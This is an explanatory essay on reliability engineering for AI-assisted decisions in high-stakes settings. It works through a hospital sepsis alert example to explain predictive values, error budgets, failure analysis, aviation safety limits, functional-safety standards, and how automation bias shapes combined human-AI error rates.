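# Reliability Engineering for AI-Assisted Decisions in High-Stakes Settings

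## What an AI-assisted decision is and what makes it reliable

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after receiving output from an AI system, such as a recommendation, a score or an alert. People now make such decisions in many settings where mistakes can do serious harm. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose record has triggered an alert. A judge considers bail with a risk score in the file, and a benefits officer reviews a claim that software has marked as suspicious. Pilots and military commanders choose among options that a planning system has ranked.

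Reliability engineering is the practice of estimating how often a system will fail, finding out why, and changing the design to make failures rarer or less harmful. Engineers developed it for machinery and electronics. It is harder to apply to AI-assisted decisions because part of the system is a person, and the AI's advice changes what that person does. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concluded that people cannot count as independent judges of the AI recommendations they receive, which rules out treating the person as a separate safeguard.

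### From data to action

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department with a fever. Nurses and laboratory machines enter her temperature, pulse and blood results into an electronic record. An aid, in this case a statistical model fitted to past patients' records, uses these entries to estimate the probability of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the estimate passes a threshold chosen by the hospital, an alert appears on a clinician's screen. The clinician considers the alert alongside the patient's appearance, her history and the rest of her chart, then decides whether to order antibiotics. If the clinician orders them, a nurse gives them to the patient.

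Any of these steps can fail. A blood result may arrive late, the developers may have fitted the model to a different kind of patient, the clinician may never see the alert, and the order may get lost. A decision can also fail when every part seems to work. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair.

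The sepsis aid only gives advice, whereas automation, as the 2022 National Academies committee defined it, performs tasks independently, without continuous input from an operator. A practical way to distinguish them is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. If nobody responds to the sepsis alert, the patient gets no drug. But if the same software ordered antibiotics unless a clinician cancelled the order within ten minutes, the hospital would have automated the decision and left the clinician a veto.

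Public agencies use AI systems both to make decisions directly and to materially inform officials' decisions. *Strategies for Integrating AI into State and Local Government Decision Making* (Ghani, Langston and colleagues, 2025), National Academies guidance for the officials who buy and oversee such systems, covers both uses. An agency can move from one to the other unintentionally. Michigan wrongly accused around 40,000 residents of unemployment insurance fraud on the basis of a state AI system. The system had a faulty algorithm and inadequate human oversight, according to the National Academies' *Improving How State and Local Governments Use AI* (2025). If an official has neither the time nor the information to disagree with a system, their signature does little to make the decision assisted rather than automated.

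Researchers use the word "automation" more loosely, for machines that advise as well as machines that act. The 2022 committee likewise treated AI as a highly capable form of automation, and it based many of its findings on about forty years of research into how people work with automated systems. Several claims about today's aids therefore rest on experiments with much older decision-support software.

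### Reliability as an engineering claim

Pan and colleagues call an AI system reliable when clear evidence shows that it does its job dependably, for a length of time and in a set of conditions that somebody has specified beforehand. Engineers express the core of this as a probability. If T is the time at which a system first fails, its reliability over a period t is

R(t) = P(T > t),

the probability that the first failure comes later than t. For an aid it is often more natural to count decisions than hours. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, a run of 100 decisions passes without failure only about 37% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since one bad software update or one faulty sensor affects many cases at once, so the formula is a first approximation.

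The probability has no meaning until someone specifies a definition of failure, an operational envelope and the evidence. Pan and colleagues draw these three as a triangle.

A **definition of failure** specifies which events count as failures. For the sepsis aid, a missed case clearly counts, but the hospital must also decide whether to count an alert that comes four hours late, or a correct alert on a screen that nobody watches. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, so that a privacy breach or an unauthorised action counts even if the patient does well. For generative systems (those that produce text, often with a written chain of reasoning), they also count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. If the system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person (abstention), they count that as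 a success. This last rule is sensible but incomplete. An aid that abstained on every patient would never fail under it, so the hospital would also have to count how many cases the aid hands back.

The **operational envelope**, or operational domain, is the set of users, inputs and conditions for which the developers built and tested the system. The sepsis aid's envelope might be adults in an emergency department, with blood results available within an hour and a trained clinician reading the alerts. A reliability figure from that envelope does not apply to a children's ward. Pan and colleagues also include hostile conditions and expected changes in the inputs, because users will eventually encounter both.

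**Evidence** combines tests before deployment with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards. It applies only to the exact configuration it was collected from, and may no longer hold if the model, prompt or workflow changes. The 40,000 false accusations in Michigan show that a great many people were harmed, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of claims the system assessed. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports that lack such a count only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

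This is a perspective paper. The triangle restates ordinary reliability practice and is hard to dispute. The rule about invalid reasoning, however, is a proposal, and it is demanding to apply because someone has to judge the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Why benchmark accuracy is not reliability

Developers usually report how well an aid does on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases with known answers. The main figure is accuracy, the share of cases the aid gets right. Pan and colleagues hold that average benchmark accuracy measures only what a system is capable of, not how likely it is to perform correctly, without unacceptable side effects, each time someone uses it.

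Suppose the hospital makes 100,000 assisted decisions a year about possible sepsis, and 2% of the patients truly have it. That 2% is the base rate. The aid has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alert for 90% of the patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning that it raises no alert for 90% of the patients who do not. The year then looks like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
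|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,800 | 9,800 | 11,600 |
| No alert | 200 | 88,200 | 88,400 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The aid misses 200 patients and raises 9,800 false alarms. Of its 11,600 alerts, 1,800 are correct, or about 15.5%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it is the figure that matters most to a clinician looking at an alert. Writing p for the base rate, the general formula is

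positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Here that gives 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 0.155. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, is 88,200 out of 88,400, or 99.8%. This is only slightly higher than the 98% of all patients who had no sepsis to begin with.

The aid is right for 90,000 of the 100,000 patients, so its accuracy is 90%. A program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate and miss all 2,000 cases. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but a missed case can kill a patient, while a false alert usually takes up a clinician's time and leads to an unnecessary course of antibiotics.

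Accuracy also doesn't show the effect of the base rate. Suppose the developers had tested the aid on a benchmark in which half the patients had sepsis, a convenient way to collect enough cases. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy would all still be 90%, but the positive predictive value would also be 90%, so nine in ten alerts would be correct. In the emergency department, fewer than one in six of the same aid's alerts are correct. The actual gap could be larger, because this comparison assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% for new patients, and they may well not.

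These figures all describe the aid's output, but what happens to the patients depends on how clinicians respond to it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

No blanket policy achieves appropriate reliance. If the clinicians always followed the aid, the hospital would make 10,000 wrong decisions a year, of which 200 would leave a sick patient untreated. If they dismissed every alert and treated nobody, they would make 2,000 wrong decisions, but each would leave a patient with sepsis untreated. A clinician who dismissed every alert would be right about 84% of the time, so the habit would be easy to acquire. To do better than either policy, the clinicians would have to use evidence other than the alert. Treating a patient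 after a false alarm is therefore automation bias only when the chart or the patient gave the clinician good reason to think the alert was wrong.

### The National Academies and the standing of their publications

Much of the expert guidance on assisted decisions in the United States comes from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Congress established the National Academy of Sciences in 1863 as a private institution to advise the nation on science and technology, and the academies for engineering and medicine followed in 1964 and 1970. Existing members elect new ones, and the three academies publish jointly. They are not regulators, and their advice is not binding.

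Their publications differ a good deal in authority, and a **consensus study report** carries the most. A committee of experts gathers evidence, deliberates and agrees on a text, typically with findings, conclusions and recommendations. The report represents the National Academies' position on the question. A **workshop proceedings** records what people said at an event. The opinions are the individual speakers' own, and neither the other participants nor the planning committee endorse them. A **rapid expert consultation** is a short text by a few named specialists on a narrow question. It represents its authors' own view and contains no policy recommendations.

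Outside experts review all three before release, but by different criteria. The National Academies' *Guidelines for the Review of Products* tells reviewers of a consensus study to judge whether the evidence and argument support its conclusions, not whether they themselves agree. Reviewers of a proceedings check whether it reports the workshop accurately, so a reviewed proceedings may still contain a speaker's mistaken opinion, accurately reported.

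Two consensus studies from the National Academies matter most for assisted decisions. An eleven-member committee led by Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of complex situations, wrote *Human-AI Teaming*. The Air Force Research Laboratory requested the study and funded it through a subcontract, and its main subject is military command and control. The committee started in May 2021 and had nine months, so it finished before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts benchmark accuracy with the far stricter demands of safety engineering. It deals only with physical harm to people, property or the environment, and it describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. Its committee acknowledged that purely digital systems such as chatbots can do harm but did not focus on them.

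The other publications have less weight. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) is the proceedings of four workshop sessions from the summer of 2024. The guidance by Ghani and colleagues is a rapid expert consultation with four authors. It comes closest to the benefits office because it focuses on decisions that affect services, rights and resource allocation. *Implications of Recent Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a more recent publication of the same type on a different subject. In *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (September 2026), Kearney singled out publications on cybersecurity, the future of work and the life sciences.

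A hospital can apply the two consensus studies with some confidence. The 2025 committee listed diagnostic assistance and imaging among its examples of safety-critical systems, and a missed case of sepsis is clearly physical harm. Applying either study to a court or a benefits office requires an inference. The 2022 committee gave that inference some support by stating that many of its research objectives hold outside the military, and there is no obvious reason why a score would influence an official less than a military officer. But a false accusation of fraud or a needlessly long detention falls outside the 2025 committee's definition of harm, and neither committee set out to determine what error rate would be tolerable in courts or benefits offices.

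## Defining failure and setting a tolerable error rate

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on what the errors do to people, so safety engineers start with the harm and derive the rate from it. The 2025 National Academies committee, adapting an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines risk as a combination of how often physical harm occurs and how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level society accepts in a given context, and engineers call a system safe once its risk falls below that level.

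A safe system can therefore still hurt people, and someone must decide how much harm is acceptable. The committee wants engineers, companies, regulators and the public to decide this together, and it expects the acceptable level to vary. Air forces accept risks in an aircraft that airlines would not, and the Wright brothers accepted more than either. A limit on harm can also be too strict. Suppose a hospital's clinicians miss 300 cases of sepsis a year without a decision aid and would miss 50 with one. If the hospital rejected the aid because its limit was 10, 250 more patients a year would go untreated.

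Once a limit is agreed, the engineers list the harms the system could cause, estimate the probability and severity of each, and change the design until the risk is low enough. During this process, they usually divide the overall target among the system's parts.

### Listing the ways an aid can fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method for making the list. Engineers go through a system step by step. For each way a step can fail, they write down the cause, the effect, the signal that would reveal it and the control that would prevent it or limit the damage. According to the National Academies committee, machine-learning researchers do not generally work this way. Pan and colleagues adapted the method to AI in a table of twelve failure modes, many of them specific to agents that use software tools. The table below applies their columns to the sepsis aid. Its last two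 rows are adapted from theirs, and the others are illustrations.

| Failure mode | Typical cause | Detection signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | Unusual symptoms, or a blood result not yet in the record | Later diagnosis of sepsis in a patient who had no alert | A check that does not depend on the aid's score |
| False alarm | Another illness with a similar pulse and temperature | Share of alerts that later tests fail to confirm | A higher alert threshold, or a quick second test |
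| Late advice | Slow laboratory or software timeout | Time from first abnormal reading to alert | A deadline after which a clinician assesses the patient without the aid |
| Confident wrong answer | Training that rewards correct answers but not accurate probabilities | Errors among cases the aid scored as near-certain | Recalibration, and abstention in doubtful cases |
| Advice outside the domain | Children, a new blood analyser, a changed treatment policy | Inputs unlike the training data, or more errors on a fixed set of known cases | Passing the case to a clinician, and retesting the aid |

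Staff discover a false alarm fairly quickly, because a clinician examines the patient and the tests come back negative. A missed case produces no alert, so the hospital learns of it only if somebody later diagnoses sepsis and checks whether there had been one. A hospital that counted only the failures its staff noticed on the day would count mostly false alarms.

The rows also overlap. If the aid gives a sick child a very low score, the event is a missed case, a confident wrong answer and advice outside the domain. The hospital needs a rule for assigning each event to one row, or it will count the same harm several times.

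In most of these rows no part has broken, as with the technician who followed a superseded procedure. Traditional safety analysis concentrates on faults, such as a cracked pipe or a failed sensor. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers cases where a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities or is misused in a foreseeable way. Aids built with machine learning normally fail in this way.

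FMEA covers only the failures that somebody thought of. The committee expects many of these systems to meet situations that nobody foresaw, and it wants developers to detect such cases in use, collect data on them and retrain the system. FMEA also tends to make the controls in the last column look stronger than they are. Several of them depend on a clinician, and Pan and colleagues list automation bias and unclear escalation paths among the conditions that determine whether anyone catches a technical failure.

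### Weighing failures by severity

To compare the rows, engineers combine probability and severity. Pan and colleagues give the simple form:

risk ≈ probability of a failure × expected severity if it happens.

In the hospital's year of 100,000 decisions, the aid misses 200 cases (a probability of 0.002 per decision) and raises 9,800 false alarms (0.098), so false alarms are 49 times as common. Risk here is probability multiplied by severity. If the clinicians judge a missed case to be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, and give a false alarm a severity of 1, the risk per decision is 0.2 for missed cases and 0.098 for false alarms, which makes missed cases the bigger problem. If they judged a missed case to be only 30 times as harmful, the risk from missed cases would be 0.06, and false alarms would be the bigger problem.

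The same calculation helps to set the alert threshold. Suppose a lower threshold would raise sensitivity from 90% to 95% but cut specificity from 90% to 80%. Misses would fall to 100 and false alarms would rise to 19,600. If a miss counts as 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the year's total harm would barely change, from 29,800 units to 29,600, but less of it would fall on patients whose condition was missed and more on patients with false alarms.

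An average can hide rare disasters, because a thousand failures of severity 1 add as much to the total as a single failure of severity 1,000. Few people would consider the two equivalent. Pan and colleagues warn that this matters especially for AI agents, because most of their failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The National Academies committee wants developers to divide test sets into scenarios and state the severity of harm for each. Developers would then have to keep risk below the limit even if the dangerous scenarios were more common than expected.

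Aviation regulators deal with the problem by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on safety assessment for large aircraft, grades failure conditions as follows:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
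| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. Extra work for the crew counts as an effect, so a failure that overloads the pilots is hazardous even if nothing else goes wrong. A hospital that copied this approach would have to treat the workload from 9,800 false alarms as a safety problem and work out how many alerts a clinician can handle before some go unread.

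The figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, comes from a rough estimate. In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority, which was certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all system failures together. Checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ for each. The FAA has kept the number because the aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe in service.

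With a few narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Comparing machine learning with one in a billion

In its summary, the 2025 National Academies committee gave 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for the error rate of a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component. It compared this with the 97.0% accuracy of the best computer vision algorithm on ImageNet, a benchmark in which software names the object in a photograph, and concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves.

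The committee formally found that current components fall short of safety-critical standards for two reasons. The statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events, and nobody can guarantee that the components will work equally well in every condition they meet. Both problems follow from how developers train the components. Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error on a set of examples, so a type of patient that appears in one of every 10,000 examples has almost no influence on the resulting model. Even a model that made no errors on its training examples could make errors on new ones.

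The committee wants researchers to improve four qualities of these components:

- **Uncertainty quantification** means that the component reports how unsure it is about each individual case, reliably enough that low uncertainty guarantees high accuracy.
- **Traceability and explanation** would let engineers trace an error back to particular training data, or to use outside the operational domain.
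- **Competence modelling** is the ability to detect an input that the component was never trained to handle, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease.
- **Robustness** means staying accurate when the input varies within a known range.

Of the failures in the table for the sepsis aid, the first of these would help prevent confident wrong answers, and competence modelling would help prevent advice outside the domain. Traceability would not prevent any failure at the time, but it would let the hospital identify what to repair.

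The committee regards some error as inherent in machine learning and does not expect better components to be enough, so the engineer's task is to build a system with a lower failure rate than its components can achieve alone. A car might combine its cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because these can still work when the cameras' object recognition fails.

The comparison behind this argument has several faults. The 97.0% figure comes from Tan and Le's *EfficientNet* (2019), which introduced a family of image-recognition networks. It is the network's top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The network's first guess was right 84.3% of the time. The result was also about five years old by the committee's cut-off date, the end of 2024. Even in 2019 it was not clearly the best result, since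 Tan and Le's comparison excluded both models pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images and systems that combined several networks.

The figures also use different units. Benchmark error is a share of images, while the aviation limit is a probability per flight hour, and the committee's summary gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹. Comparing them requires further assumptions. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so software that misread 3% of them would make 1,080 errors an hour. If every error were catastrophic, the software would need an error rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image to meet the aviation limit, a far wider gap than the committee suggested. But most misread frames do no harm, because the next frame corrects them or the object doesn't matter. We can't calculate the gap without knowing how many errors lead to harm.

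Aviation also applies the 10⁻⁹ limit only to catastrophic conditions, and it does not rely on a single component to meet it. If two independent units each have a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

So the size of the gap means little, but the committee's conclusion holds. A newer algorithm that was wrong on one image in 1,000 would still need other safeguards wherever an error could kill. Aircraft designers already look for reliability in the whole system, as the committee advises, and the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would require this even if a component were nearly perfect.

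Extra layers work only if they fail for different reasons. Six fully independent image recognisers, each wrong 3% of the time, would all be wrong on the same image less than once in a billion images. Real recognisers would do much worse, because a photograph that is too dark for one is likely to be too dark for the rest. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that their failures are independent.

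### An error budget for the sepsis aid

A target of one failure in a billion decisions would be meaningless for the hospital, because at 100,000 decisions a year it would allow one failure every 10,000 years. The hospital has to derive its own limit, and can then work backwards from it to determine what each safeguard must achieve.

Suppose it decides, after consulting clinicians and patients, that 10 missed cases a year are tolerable. The aid misses 200 of the 2,000 patients with sepsis. Other safeguards must therefore catch 190 of those 200:

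required catch rate = 1 − (tolerable misses / misses by the aid) = 1 − 10/200 = 95%.

With a more sensitive aid, the safeguards would have to catch a smaller share of the missed cases. At 95% sensitivity, the aid would miss 100 cases, and the safeguards would have to catch 90% of them. At 99%, they would have to catch half of the missed cases. The hospital could do without the safeguards only if sensitivity reached 99.5%.

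The hospital might try to reach 95% with two safeguards. A nurse reviews patients who had no alert and finds 80% of the missed cases, which leaves 40. A fixed rule based on blood pressure then flags 75% of those, which leaves 10. This meets the target only if the rule catches 75% of the patients whom both the aid and the nurse missed, and these patients are likely to have the least typical symptoms. If the rule catches only half of them, 20 people go untreated, twice as many as the target allows. The hospital therefore has to measure each safeguard on the cases that earlier checks missed, not on sepsis patients in general.

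The safeguards can raise false alarms too. The 200 missed patients are among 88,400 who had no alert, or one in 442. A check that wrongly flagged 10% of the healthy patients in that group would add 8,820 false alarms to the 9,800 that the aid already raises.

The 95% figure assumes that all 1,800 patients with a correct alert receive treatment. If 1% of those alerts arrive too late or clinicians dismiss them, the resulting 18 failures alone would exceed the hospital's error budget of 10. Even five such failures would leave room for only five among the cases that the aid missed, and the required catch rate would rise to 97.5%.

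Most of these safeguards are people, and aviation offers little help in estimating how reliable they are. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight-crew errors. It lets designers rely on the crew to handle a failure if the task takes no exceptional skill and is realistic given the information the pilots have, the complexity of the action and the time available. The hospital needs a percentage for its budget, and it can get one only by measuring how often clinicians who have seen no alert find the patient anyway. Proving by tests that the whole system misses no more than 10 cases a year is harder still.

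### Functional-safety standards and AI

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as brakes or emergency shutdown controls. Its general standard for electronic systems is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. Other bodies have written standards for particular industries, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and DO-178C for aircraft software.

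Engineers who follow this approach give each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how severe the consequences of its failure would be. The National Academies committee gave traffic lights as a possible example of level 1 and electronic flight controls, whose failure could be catastrophic, as one of level 4. A higher level requires a lower failure rate, stricter design rules, more testing and more redundancy (spare parts or channels that take over when one fails).

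Safety engineers conventionally specify what each component should do, then check it against that specification. Machine learning fits badly into this approach because a learned component has training examples in place of a specification. Many current standards do not directly address machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC are trying to fill the gap through a joint committee on AI. This effort first produced a technical report, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which describes risks and available methods for three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The hospital's blood-pressure rule resembles the second use because it is a simple check that does not depend on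 the aid. The match is loose because the sepsis aid controls no equipment and a clinician makes the decision.

A technical report describes methods but imposes no requirements. The joint committee is now preparing a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would impose them. Part 1 contains the requirements, which engineers are to apply together with existing functional-safety standards, according to the German standards body's project notice, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposed that Part 2 give guidance on the same subjects. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Carmakers already have their own document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024).

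Even a finished specification is unlikely to include the hospital's figure of 10 missed cases. The National Academies committee thinks tolerable risk depends on the particular combination of application, setting and exposed population, so the hospital and its patients would still have to choose the number.

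## How the errors of person and system combine: the National Academies' finding

The hospital's error budget requires other safeguards, mostly people, to catch 95% of the sepsis cases that the aid misses. *Human-AI Teaming* points out that in real use clinicians see the aid's output before they decide, and that it influences what they look for and what they conclude. Testing clinicians on old patient records without the aid may therefore give an unreliable estimate of their catch rate.

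The National Academies committee concluded that people tend to anchor on a recommendation, taking it as a starting point and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it. The committee compared this to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A clinician who examines a patient before seeing the aid's score can offer a second opinion, while one who starts from the score is checking a proposal and may stop looking once it seems acceptable.

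In reliability engineering, two components work in parallel if either can do the job alone, so the system fails only when both fail. They work in series if the system needs both, so it fails when either does. The committee held that people work with AI systems "in a serial manner" rather than in parallel, and that this makes the pair less reliable.

### The experiments behind the finding

One of the oldest and most informative experiments the committee cited is in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). The researchers asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather, and randomly assigned ten to each of three versions of a planning program. In the first version, the pilots drew their own routes on a map and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. The second version also proposed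 a route if the pilot asked for one. The third proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

Every pilot planned the same four flights. The researchers chose the third, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer would handle it badly. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Of the ten pilots who drew their own routes, one chose that path. Three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion chose it, as did four of the ten who received one automatically.

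The pilots who accepted the bad route had thought before approving it. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out more than one type of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own. Several considered going west but rejected that route solely because of moderate turbulence late in it. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

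The first flight is a better example. Pilots who drew their own routes had to build them one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the path ran close to a storm. Six of the ten chose to stay further away. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 took the computer's route, which passed closer to the storm, and they typically judged it on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable, but the suggestion had changed which evidence the pilots examined. The researchers admitted the same oversight, as they had not predicted that anyone would want a wider margin.

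On the second flight, the computer's advice was good. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south of a storm and into headwinds, so they used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions took the better northern route.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, found the same two-sided pattern in a different task. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which shows the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display, which shows what action to take. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. Inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots with no aid, especially if it came as a command or the type of icing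 was unfamiliar.

Pilots find it hard to overrule an aid in icing conditions because they have little other evidence. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) explained in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* that crews received little if any information about how ice was affecting an aircraft's performance and control.

The National Academies committee cited several other studies. Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that air traffic controllers performed better on their own than with an imperfect system for detecting conflicts between aircraft. Kibbe and McDowell found in 1995 that image analysts who received recommendations from target-recognition software rarely did better than either the analysts or the software alone. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull found that when software highlighted likely targets in a scene, people more often missed the targets it had not highlighted. Their experiments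 are the most relevant to the sepsis aid's missed cases, because a patient with sepsis and no alert is similar to a target that the software did not highlight.

### The 30–60% figure

The committee also wrote that when an AI system is wrong, people are "much more likely (30–60%)" to make errors than when they receive no advice. It credited the range to Layton and colleagues, Sarter and Schroeder, and a 1999 study by Olson and Sarter, but didn't specify which result gave which end or what the percentage measured.

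Given the original data from Layton and colleagues, the committee's figure makes sense only as a difference in percentage points. The share of pilots who chose the bad route rose from 10% without suggestions to 40% with automatic ones. That increase of 30 percentage points matches the lower end of the committee's range, while the relative increase of 300% is far outside it.

The figure is also very imprecise, because the 30 points represent three pilots. Suppose the suggestions had no effect and five of these 20 pilots would have chosen the bad route anyway. Random assignment would still produce a gap of three or more pilots between the two groups about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, since Sarter and Schroeder found wrong advice harmful in a different task. Experiments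 since 2024 are a better guide to its size with current systems.

Even so, an effect of this size would be far too large for the hospital. If the lack of an alert made clinicians 30 percentage points more likely to miss a patient, 60 more of the aid's 200 missed cases would go untreated each year, and the hospital's limit is 10.

### A formula for team error

The experiments show why one accuracy figure for the aid and one for the person are not enough to predict how the two will do together. The calculation also needs to know how often the person errs after wrong advice and how often after right advice. The aid is either right or wrong in each case, so the two possibilities add up to the total:

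team error = P(aid wrong) × P(person errs, given aid wrong) + P(aid right) × P(person errs, given aid right).

Here "person errs" refers to the final decision, after the person has seen the advice. Writing q for the aid's error rate, a for the person's error rate after wrong advice and b for their error rate after right advice, this becomes

team error = qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose a clinician working alone and an aid each err in 10% of cases, and each case has two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 1% of cases and both right in 81%, and they disagree in the other 18%. The team's error rate is 1% only if someone resolves every disagreement correctly. If the clinician settled disagreements by tossing a coin, half of those decisions would be wrong, and the team's error rate would be 1% + 9% = 10%, the same as either member's alone.

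Now suppose that the clinician sees the advice first. When the aid is wrong, the clinician errs in 50% of cases, and when it is right, in 4%. The team error is then

0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 0.086, or 8.6%.

The aid reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.6%, still far above 1%. The table shows the error rate for more and less accurate aids if the clinician responds to their advice in the same way.

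| Aid's error rate | Aid alone | Clinician alone | Clinician with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 13.2% |

With an aid that errs in 20% of cases, the clinician would do better to work alone. If h is the clinician's error rate without the aid, the break-even point is

q = (h − b) / (a − b) = (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.50 − 0.04) ≈ 13%.

An aid with a higher error rate than this makes the clinician's decisions worse on average.

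In the first row, the aid alone errs in 5% of cases, but the clinician who uses it errs in 6.3%, because the clinician overrules more good advice than bad. With these numbers, the clinician and the aid together err less often than either alone only if the aid's error rate is between about 7.4% and 13%.

The example keeps a and b fixed while the aid's error rate changes, but clinicians who noticed that an aid was wrong one time in five would probably follow it less often. They would catch more of its errors and reject more of its good advice, and the break-even point would move. The example also assumes that a clinician without the aid would err in 10% of cases whether or not the aid would have been right, which is often false because some cases are harder than others.

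### Shared difficulty and influence

Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi studied this problem in computer-aided mammography, where software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray and a human reader decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. They borrowed from the theory of software diversity, in which several teams write the same program separately and engineers estimate how often the versions will fail on the same input. They treated the reader and the software as two different components whose chances of failure vary from case to case.

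The standard measure of how far two kinds of error occur together is their covariance:

P(both wrong) = P(aid wrong) × P(person wrong) + covariance.

The covariance is zero when the errors are independent. In the worked example, where the clinician has seen the advice, the aid is wrong in 10% of cases and the clinician in 8.6%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.86% of cases. Both are actually wrong in 5%, so the covariance is about 4.1 percentage points. In the formula's notation, the covariance equals q(1 − q)(a − b), so it grows with the gap between the person's error rates after wrong and right advice.

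Part of that gap may arise because the person and the system tend to err on the same cases, even without influence between them. Suppose half of a clinic's X-rays are easy and half are hard, and the reader and the software each err on 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% overall. Even if the reader never sees the software's marks, both will be wrong on 1.64% of the X-rays instead of 1%, because their errors are concentrated in the same half.

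The covariance can also be negative. If the software errs on 18% of the X-rays that the reader finds easy and only 2% of those that the reader finds hard, both are wrong on just 0.36% of all X-rays. A clinic choosing between two equally accurate aids therefore has reason to prefer the one that errs mostly on X-rays its readers find easy.

The aid's influence on the person adds to any existing covariance between their errors, and it may be strongest in hard cases. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports experiments in which people classified shapes with automated help. When the task was difficult, participants sought help more often and were more influenced by it. A hard case can therefore raise the risk in two ways, because the person is more likely to be wrong without help and more likely to follow the aid, which may also be less accurate.

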